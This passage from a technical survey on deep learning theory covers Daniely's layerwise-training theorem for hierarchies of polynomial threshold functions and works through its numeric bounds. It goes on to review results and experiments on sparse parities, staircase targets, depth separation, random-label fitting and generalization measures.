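After the first layer, the scores of the first-level labels have the right signs on the training examples, but some may be as small as 1/(4B) in magnitude. The second-level polynomials need inputs close to 1 or −1. For example, if −1 means true, the polynomial for AND is (1 + s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂)/2, which should be negative when both bits are true. If both scores are −0.2, it equals 0.28, which has the wrong sign.

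Extra layers between the levels fix this. Replacing a score s by 1.5s − 0.5s³ leaves 0, 1 and −1 unchanged and moves every other score between −1 and 1 away from 0. Starting from 0.2, six such steps give 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995. The polynomial isn't built into the network, but each layer's random features can approximate it, so the minimum of the convex loss is about as low as the loss after such a step, or lower. The proof applies this reasoning repeatedly.

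1. Suppose some polynomial p of the current scores predicts a label with a margin. The next layer can then do nearly as well, by approximating p(s) minus the label's current score, which the residual connection already supplies.
2. The first layer therefore predicts every label in L₁.
3. Once a layer predicts a label correctly on all examples, each further layer multiplies that label's loss by at most e^(−γ), up to a small optimisation error, where γ is the smaller of 1/B and ξ, divided by 32.
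4. When the loss of every label in Lᵢ₋₁ has fallen to ξ/(8m²), all their scores are within ξ of the true labels, and the next layer predicts the labels in Lᵢ.

The resulting theorem requires a depth D above r · (ln(8m/ξ)/γ + 1), with the fraction rounded up. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it gives

width = (M + 1)⁴ n^(2K) / γ^(2K+4),

expected error = D² · n · width / m.

The error here is the probability that at least one of the n labels is wrong. The width comes from the number of random features needed to approximate the polynomial. A polynomial of degree K and coefficient norm M has norm C of order M(n/γ)^(K/2) in the features' kernel space. About (C/γ)² features would approximate it to within γ on average. For the proof, the approximation must hold on all training examples at once, and the method used to ensure this squares the number of features. The error bound comes from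 counting the D · n · width trained weights, with a further factor of D because small changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer.

The theorem also covers images and texts in which every position has its own labels. If each label depends on labels at w nearby positions, wn replaces n in the width.

### The bounds in numbers

Consider 100 labels and at most 100 input coordinates, with K = 2 and M = 1. Daniely proves that any (K,M)-PTF has suitable values of B and ξ if M is doubled:

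ξ = 1/(2KM(n + 1)^((K+1)/2)) = 1/(4 · 101^1.5) ≈ 1/4060,

B = 2M(n + 1)^(K/2) = 202.

Since ξ is smaller than 1/B, γ is ξ/32, or about 1/130,000. With M doubled to 2, the required width is

3⁴ · 100⁴ · 130,000⁸ ≈ 7 × 10⁵⁰.

If each label depends on only two earlier ones, better values are available: B = 3 and ξ = 1/8. Then γ = 1/256, and the width is

3⁴ · 100⁴ · 256⁸ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁹.

A table listing the answer for every 100-bit input would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries. The smaller width is about an eighth of that number, and the larger width far exceeds it.

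These figures come from setting K = 2 in the theorem's formula. But the proof relies on an approximation lemma that covers only polynomials of degree up to K, and the sharpening polynomial is a cubic. When K is below 3, the proof therefore supports the formula only with 3 in place of K, which raises the two widths to about 10⁶⁵ and 10³⁸.

The required depth is also large. With a million examples and γ = 1/256, each level takes about 4600 layers, because the proof relies on each layer reducing the loss by only 0.4%. For three levels and an error of 1%, the K = 2 formulas require roughly 10⁴³ examples, more than the number of possible 100-bit inputs.

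"Polynomial" in this theorem means polynomial for a fixed K. In general, 1/γ grows like n^((K+1)/2), so the width grows like n^(K²+5K+2). At K = 2 this is n¹⁶, so doubling the number of labels multiplies the width by 65,536. When each label depends on two earlier ones, the width grows like n⁴, and doubling n multiplies it by 16. In both cases the number of levels affects only the depth, which is proportional to r, and the number of examples, which depends on the depth. Daniely considers his bounds far from optimal, and nothing in the argument suggests that practical networks need such sizes.

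### What the theorem assumes

Daniely describes the supervision as extremely strong, because every example has to come with all its labels. In practice, a photograph of a dog may carry the label "dog" but not "animal". A learner that has all the labels doesn't need a network, because it can use the feature expansion to find which labels are degree-2 PTFs of the input, then which of the others are degree-2 PTFs of those, and so on. For 100 labels, on the order of 50 million examples keep the chance of any wrong label near 1%. The theorem doesn't make a new class of functions learnable, so it matters for what it proves about training networks.

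Daniely says that hierarchies remain efficiently learnable when each example has just one positive label, but it is an open problem whether gradient training of a network succeeds in that setting. If the data contain only the top label, the hardness results apply.

The margin condition is mild when each label depends on a few earlier ones, since M is then 1, but stricter when a label depends on many. For a majority of 101 earlier labels, the scores must be within 1/202 of the true values. This makes γ about 25 times smaller than for labels that depend on two others, so each level needs correspondingly more layers. The result is impractical for halfspaces with exponentially large weights because the required width grows like M⁴.

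The training procedure also differs from ordinary SGD. The theorem requires only an approximate minimum of each convex problem, which any convex solver could find, whereas ordinary SGD could step into the region where the loss is infinite. The approximation must be very accurate. For a million examples, ξ = 1/8 and γ = 1/256, training must continue until the gradient is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is smaller than the rounding error of standard double-precision arithmetic. In practice, people train all layers together. Daniely expects this to work better, because higher layers can start to use a feature as soon as it is good enough, but he has not proved it.

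### Human labels as a source of hierarchies

Daniely argues that hierarchies of labels are common because people supply them. Someone who can recognise cars can also point out wheels, windows and curves, and the internet contains a vast number of such labels, from very simple to very complex. He concludes that supervised learning is tractable with the right supervision.

His "brain dump" model makes part of this argument precise. The labeller's brain is a circuit with r layers of d bits, in which every bit depends on K bits of the layer before. For each layer, the labeller provides q extra labels. Each label is the majority of k randomly chosen bits of that layer, where k is odd and each chosen bit is randomly negated or left unchanged. The theorem shows that if q exceeds order k²d ln|X|, up to logarithmic factors, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, then the labels almost certainly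 have a hierarchy with r levels, degree K and coefficient norm O(kd^K).

The proof recovers the circuit's bits from the labels. A majority of three bits agrees with any one of them three-quarters of the time when the other two are random, so averaging all the labels that involve a given bit, with the signs corrected, gives a good estimate of that bit. Every label on the next layer is the sign of a sum of degree-K polynomials in these bits, so it is a PTF of the labels on the layer below.

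For d = 1000, k = 3 and all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, the formula requires about 6 million labels per layer, before constants and logarithms. The coefficient norm is also large, and for K = 2 its fourth power alone contributes a factor of order d⁸ to the width.

The random choice of labels is the weak point of the analogy. It ensures that the labels contain enough information to reconstruct every bit in every layer, which makes the circuit learnable. People label the things they have words for, which may leave whole layers of the circuit without labels. If t consecutive layers have no labels, the next labels can depend on the earlier ones through polynomials of degree K^(t+1). With K = 2 and three missing layers, this degree is 16, and the width bound grows at least like n³². Daniely leaves to future work the task of testing whether real data have such hierarchies, given enough labels.

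### Learning from the final label alone

Without intermediate labels, training needs some other detectable signal of the intermediate steps. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes the criterion that depth helps to learn a composition when each layer makes a new low-degree signal detectable in the representation built by the previous layers. The parity of many random bits fails this criterion because every product of fewer of those bits is uncorrelated with the label. Three recent lines of work study targets that meet it.

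*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a random hierarchy model, a kind of grammar. The label is a symbol. A randomly chosen rule rewrites it as s new symbols, other rules rewrite each of those, and after L rounds the resulting string of sᴸ symbols is the input. Every symbol has R possible rules, and no block of s symbols can come from two different symbols. The learner receives only the string and the label.

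Two blocks are synonyms if they come from the same symbol. Synonyms give the same label probabilities, and the proof assumes that blocks from different symbols give measurably different ones. Training starts with the bottom layer, which learns to predict the label from the first block alone. It predicts poorly, but its output is close to the label probabilities given that block. The output is therefore nearly the same for synonyms and different for other blocks, so it can stand in for the hidden symbol. The next layer repeats the procedure one level up.

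The number of examples needed is about Rᴸ, times a polynomial in the other parameters. For shallow networks, heuristic arguments and experiments by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues suggest a number that grows like R^(sᴸ). With R = 4, s = 3 and L = 3, the two numbers are 64 and about 2 × 10¹⁶, before other factors. No one has yet proved that shallow networks need that many.

The method resembles Daniely's because each layer fits a linear function on random features. The network's layout must match the blocks, so the learner needs to know s. Ren and colleagues also explain when training one layer at a time goes wrong. If a lower layer fits parts of the target that belong to higher layers, later training cannot correct the error, which can grow from layer to layer. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li gave an example where layerwise training fails. The grammar avoids this problem because once the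 hidden symbol is known, the details of its block contain no further information about the label.

*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies normally distributed inputs with d coordinates. There are about d^ε hidden features, each a random quadratic polynomial of the input, and the label is a random quadratic polynomial of those features, or a function of that polynomial. When the label is the polynomial itself, it has degree 4 in the input, and a kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ examples. The hierarchical method computes a matrix from the labels and the products of pairs of degree-2 features, and keeps its leading eigenvectors, which should span the hidden features. It then repeats the calculation on the recovered features, where only about d^(2ε) coefficients are unknown.

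Counting parameters suggests that d^(2+ε) examples are enough. For d = 100 and ten hidden features, that is about 10⁵ examples, compared with 10⁸ for the kernel. In simulations with d from 80 to 140, the error and the match with the true features changed near the predicted number of examples. But the proofs only cover ε below ⅓, which means at most four features for d = 100. They also don't establish that the eigenvectors recover the hidden features, which Tabanelli and colleagues state as a conjecture. Their method computes eigenvectors directly instead of training by gradient descent.

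### A proved separation between depths

Only one of these lines of work proves both that a deep network learns the target and that shallower ones cannot represent it. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, use deep quadratic functions on d random bits, where d is a power of 2. For d = 8 the simplest example is

f = (½f₁ + f₂/√2 + f₃)/√3,

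where f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈, f₂ = x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈ and f₃ is the product of all eight bits. Each of the three parts contributes a third of the mean square of f. The learner receives the real value of f(x), not its sign, and f contains all its own intermediate steps: the pairs are visible first, and each product of four is the product of two pairs.

The learning algorithm exploits this structure. Each layer forms all products of up to two features, drawn from the inputs and the products the layer below kept. Gradient descent then fits the coefficients one at a time and sets the small ones to zero. If a product appears twice, the first copy accounts for its whole contribution and the second copy's coefficient stays at zero, so duplicates don't accumulate. For d = 1024, each layer tests about 2 million products, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ monomials in all. The number of examples in the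 theorem is polynomial but large, of order d¹⁰ up to logarithmic factors.

The proof of the lower bound replaces every activation with a Chebyshev polynomial, as the kernel methods do. A network of constant depth and polynomial width is then close, on average over random bits, to a polynomial whose degree is a power of log d. A polynomial of degree below √d misses all the higher-degree terms, which make up at least a third of the mean square of f. Every such network therefore has a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ when d is large enough.

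Here "large enough" means d far larger than in any real network. For two hidden layers, the bound on the degree contains the factor (log d)⁶⁰, and even with all other constants equal to 1, this is below √d only when d exceeds about 10³⁴⁹. The lower bound also requires smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, and weight matrices whose norms grow extremely slowly with d, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks. The upper bound uses layers that multiply features directly, but the trained network can be rewritten with cosine activations so that it meets all the conditions of the lower bound except constant depth. The proof covers only layer-by-layer training, and it is not known whether the separation holds when all layers train together.

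| Target | What reveals the intermediate steps | Examples needed | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTF hierarchy | a label for every step | polynomial for fixed K, about 10⁴³ in the example | layerwise training, unusual loss |
| Random hierarchy model | each block of the input is correlated with the label | about Rᴸ | no lower bound for shallow networks |
| Quadratic polynomial of quadratic features | eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the labels | d^(2+ε), predicted | recovery of the features is a conjecture |
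| Deep quadratic function | low-degree terms in the target itself | order d¹⁰ | layerwise training, lower bound only for enormous d |

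## Experiments: what trained networks do with low-degree targets

The convergence theorems require networks far larger than any that people train. Experiments measure how networks of ordinary size behave under ordinary training, and how the resources needed to learn a target grow with its degree.

### Sparse parity

The standard test target is the parity of k bits hidden among n, with k much smaller than n. The label is the product of the hidden bits, so the target is a (k,1)-PTF with a single monomial, and the learner only has to find that monomial. This takes few examples. With 50 bits and k = 3 there are 19,600 candidates, and each wrong one fits a random example half the time, so 21 examples rule out all the wrong ones with probability 99%. The search is the hard part, because different parities are uncorrelated, and a candidate with all but one of the right bits predicts the label no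 better than chance. Gaussian elimination avoids the search when every label is correct, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for noisy labels.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on this target with stochastic gradient descent. They tried n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, batches of 1 to 1024 fresh examples, three loss functions, three ways of initializing the weights and 15 network designs, from single units with oscillating activations to layers of 1000 ReLUs. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. On 50 bits with k = 3, networks still found the hidden bits when 49% of the labels were wrong, so they were not doing some form of Gaussian elimination.

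In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Two observations suggest that this was not blind search ending in a lucky guess. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, as some would under blind search. Hidden layers of up to three million units also gave no proportional speed-up, although under blind search they would amount to many searches in parallel.

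The gradient explains what happens during the plateau. For one ReLU whose n weights all equal 1, with the loss −y·(output), the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of y·xᵢ over all inputs, where inputs whose bits have a sum of zero or less contribute zero. The product y·xᵢ is a parity of the other k − 1 hidden bits if bit i is one of the hidden k, and a parity of k + 1 bits otherwise. These averages are half the Fourier coefficients of majority, which shrink quickly with degree.

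For 101 bits and k = 2, the gradient has size 0.04 at the hidden bits and 0.0004 elsewhere. Averaging over 10,000 examples leaves a sampling error of 0.007, so one batch of that size is enough to identify the hidden bits. For k = 4, the gradient at the hidden bits is only 0.0004, and reducing the sampling error to 0.0001 takes 50 million examples. In general, the gradient at the hidden bits is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues used this to prove that ReLU networks converge with batches of about nᵏ examples. The proof doesn't cover the small batches that also worked in their runs.

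### Networks beside the PTF learner

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded width and depth need at least this same number, n^(k−1), of gradient steps on fresh data, up to a constant. The feature expansion has about nᵏ/k! coordinates, so both counts are n^O(k). The table compares them at three sizes taken from the comparison of training methods in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025).

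| Bits n | Hidden bits k | Candidate sets | Features of the PTF learner | n^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 79,800 | 80,201 | 400 |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 166,751 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 4 | 230,300 | 251,176 | 125,000 |

Networks need less memory than the polynomial expansion, and they can be trained without specifying k. Ten ReLUs on 30 bits have 320 trainable parameters, while the degree-4 expansion has 31,931 features. Barak and colleagues also proved that no fixed set of so few features can fit every parity with a reasonable margin, so training must have changed the features. Their small networks are therefore outside the regime of the earlier convergence proofs, where weights stay close to their starting values.

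Networks are no faster than plain search. Checking all 19,600 candidates for k = 3 and n = 50 against 21 examples takes about as much arithmetic as a few training steps for a network with 100 hidden units and batches of 32. Barak and colleagues also found that above about 30 bits, the exponent of n in the training time increases if the learning rate stays constant. They suspect that the weights drift from their starting point before the network has processed enough data to distinguish the hidden bits from the rest.

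The results above all come from training on fresh examples at every step. On a small fixed training set, networks sometimes fitted the data perfectly while test accuracy stayed at chance, and found the hidden bits only much later, a delay known as grokking. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, let networks succeed with fewer examples, but too much prevented them from learning.

### Parities of half the bits

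In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used parities of half the input bits, so the degree k grows with n and n^O(k) becomes exponential. Paren compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has fully connected layers, with a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The transformer reads the bits as a sequence.

Trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 examples, the MLP reliably learned parities on 16-bit inputs from 8000 examples and on 22-bit inputs from 80,000, about 2% of all possible 22-bit inputs. There are 705,432 parities of 11 bits out of 22, so by the dimension argument for kernels, a kernel method with 80,000 examples captures at most 11% of the mean square of such a target, averaged over all these parities. The MLP therefore did much better than any fixed kernel could, although Gaussian elimination would have needed only about 30 examples.

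By contrast, the transformer did best with 8000 examples under the fixed budget of 10,000 steps, and more data made it worse. It did worst with fresh examples at every step, failing on parities of 12 or more bits. The table gives its accuracy on 18-bit parities under the fixed budget and under a budget proportional to the number of examples, under which it trains on each example about 320 times.

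| Training examples | Fixed budget: training | Fixed budget: test | Proportional budget: training | Proportional budget: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Under the fixed budget, the transformer memorised 2400 examples but could not fit 80,000. The proportional budget mostly fixed this. On 22-bit parities, training accuracy reached 90% with 24,000 examples but only 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. So training speed was the bottleneck, not the information in the data.

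Paren also flipped up to 40% of the labels. The transformer handled the noise better, while the MLP learned longer parities and gained more from extra data. He attributes this to the transformer's stronger bias toward simple functions. But architecture may not account for the whole difference, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and it alone used dropout and weight decay, which are standard protections against fitting noise. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) partly supports his explanation. With noise in the inputs, transformers beat LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, on sparse parities and majorities but failed on Boolean functions more generally. Experiments with modified loss functions linked these failures to the same bias.

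Low-degree patterns can also keep a network from learning a better rule. In one of Paren's data sets, five short parities each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, longer one always agreed. With 8000 examples, both architectures fitted nearly all the training data. But when the perfect parity had 10 or more bits, they used it only if the five weak ones had just two bits each.

### Staircase targets

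A high-degree monomial becomes much easier to learn when the target also contains lower-degree terms that lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets on 30 random bits, the monomial x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ and the staircase

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

The staircase and the lone monomial both have degree 10. With the same training settings, the same five-layer ReLU network with 40 units per layer learned the staircase almost exactly but learned nothing of the monomial. As it learned the staircase, the Fourier coefficients of its output appeared in order of degree.

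*Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) explains why. To learn x₁x₂ alone, a network must find a pair of variables, but once it has learned x₁ from the first term, it only has to find x₂. For the whole staircase this means at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 candidates, compared with 30 million sets of ten bits for the monomial. A PTF learner with all features of degree up to 10 would have about 53 million coordinates for either target. Here the difficulty for networks depends on how the terms are connected, and the degree alone predicts it poorly.

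The terms don't have to form a single chain. In a merged staircase, some ordering of the monomials lets each one add at most one new variable to those already seen. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) uses an example on 30 bits:

z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + z₄z₅z₇ + z₁ + z₀z₄ + z₃z₇ + z₀z₁z₂z₃z₄z₆z₇.

The term z₄z₅z₇ adds two new variables if it follows the first three terms, but only one if z₀z₄ comes before it. The last term has degree 7 but adds only z₆. According to *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), two-layer networks need about n examples to learn merged staircases that depend on k bits, while linear methods on fixed features need about nᵏ. When every ordering has to add several new variables at once, Ren and colleagues describe the smallest such jump as the target's leap complexity. A parity of k bits is the extreme case, with a leap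 of k.

Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, predicted how long each step takes. Their simplified model multiplies the input by a trainable matrix, forms all products of the resulting coordinates, and takes a trainable weighted sum. If the target is a product of k different coordinates, training reduces to k + 1 numbers with the loss

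½(1 − c·b·a₁a₂⋯a_k)²,

where aᵢ is the weight on coordinate i, b is the weight on the product, and c shrinks with the standard deviation of each coordinate. All the weights start small or at zero, so the product barely moves at first and then grows quickly, which produces a plateau and a drop. If all n coordinates have variance 1/n and k is at least 2, the model's learning time, measured as steps times learning rate, grows like n^(k−½). Each further degree costs another factor of n, as in the conjecture for parities.

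Experiments tested the model on two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs of unequal variance. Measured learning times for low-degree polynomials agreed well with the predictions. The model correctly predicted that the square of a coordinate takes √2 times fewer training steps to learn than a product of two coordinates with the same variance. On staircases of up to three terms, the loss fell in as many stages as the target's degree, at roughly the predicted times. The predictions were worse for some other targets, because individual units specialise in different directions and the model does not represent individual units.

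### Training all layers together

Daniely's theorem and most related proofs analyze networks trained one layer at a time. Barak and colleagues constructed a case where this cannot work. A unit that squares its input computes a polynomial of degree 2, which has no correlation with a parity of more than two bits, so the first layer gets no signal when trained alone. When all the layers were trained together, networks with three hidden layers of such units learned parities of up to six bits out of 30 within 50,000 steps in all ten runs, because signals from the later layers guided the first.

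*Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) studies a larger example, the deep staircase, with normally distributed inputs and a first level of quadratic features. Layerwise training learns only the features that can be detected directly from the label. The rest become detectable only after a later layer has learned the detectable part and passed a signal back.

Staircase effects also appear in images. *Chain-of-Sketch* found one in a visual task where a network colours the nodes of a cycle, since colouring the first few nodes makes the next ones easy. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) studied the phases of an image's Fourier components, which carry its higher-order structure. Learning from phases is hard when all frequencies have about the same power. It was much faster with the power-law spectra of natural images, in simulations that included networks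 trained on the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The uniformly random bits usually used as inputs in parity experiments lack such structure.

### Small tests and worst-case theorems

The largest problem in Barak and colleagues' main grid has 27,405 candidate sets. A power law fitted on 10 to 30 bits is weak evidence about larger n, and it stopped holding in their longer runs. Each experiment also uses one input distribution, usually uniform bits, while the hardness theorems for juntas and the guarantee of the PTF learner concern every distribution. Those theorems are therefore consistent with a network either learning 4-bit parities quickly or failing to learn them.

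Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a different learning rate or optimiser might have worked. For this reason, Paren used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size of each weight, instead of plain stochastic gradient descent. Small tests can still rule out an explanation, as the million runs ruled out blind search.

### Random labels

The counting bounds have been tested on photographs instead of parities. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights fitted the random labels perfectly. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing would give, compared with 86% when the same network learned from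 the true labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1000 classes, a network fitted 95% of the random labels.

The network and its training were the same in both runs, so no measure that depends only on these, such as the VC dimension, can explain why one run generalised and the other didn't. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can fit any labels on m points with n coordinates. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in Inception.

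*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out the reply that training explores only a small, simple part of what a network can compute. If the effective class were simple, training and test error would be close for any labels. Test error is high on random labels, so training error would also have to be high, but it was zero. Explicit regularisation doesn't support the idea either, because Inception's test accuracy on true labels fell only from 89% to 86% without weight decay and random cropping of the images.

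### Complexity measures and test error

Other measures depend on the trained weights, so they can differ between the two runs. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested about 40 of them in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained 2187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values each. They stopped training each network at the same training loss. They then scored each measure by how well its ranking of the networks matched their ranking by the gap between training and test error. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

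| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Bound on the VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Bound from the norms of the layers' weight matrices | −0.54 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.12 |
| Path norm, from the products of weights along all paths | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 |

Sharpness measures how easily a small change in the weights raises the training loss. The VC bound's score has the wrong sign because deeper networks have a larger VC dimension but generalised better here. When only depth varied, the score was −0.91. This does not contradict the bound, which is a worst-case guarantee. The margin in the table is a raw difference between outputs, without the scaling needed for a guarantee.

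Averages hide some of the failures of these measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 measures across many pairs of settings and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction in at least one case. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same large network on small pictures of clothing with two optimisers. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam at the same learning rate lowered the path norm from about 10⁵ to about 0.1, and reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it again. The test error barely changed. A measure based on the probability that random weights fit the training data did better. It ranked three data sets by difficulty and tracked how the error fell with more examples. But it doesn't depend on the training method, so it can't capture the feature learning needed in the parity and staircase experiments.

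In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained better results by using two measures at once without combining them into one number. They took pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap, which would be 50% of the time by chance. When they measured complexity by the size of the network's outputs, and sharpness over large changes to the weights, the rate was between 1.5% and 3.4% for four types of network on CIFAR-10. The rate depended heavily on the details of the measurement. For one of the four types, with the length of the weight vector as the complexity measure, it fell from 49.5% to 3.4% when sharpness was measured over larger changes to the weights. For a wide network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales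 each layer's values), the rate was about 31%, and no pair of measures worked well.

A high correlation with test error can also come from using held-out data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives bounds for trained ImageNet networks. The main term of these bounds has a correlation of 0.99 with test error when computed from the validation images, but 0.79 when computed from the training images, the same as for training error alone.
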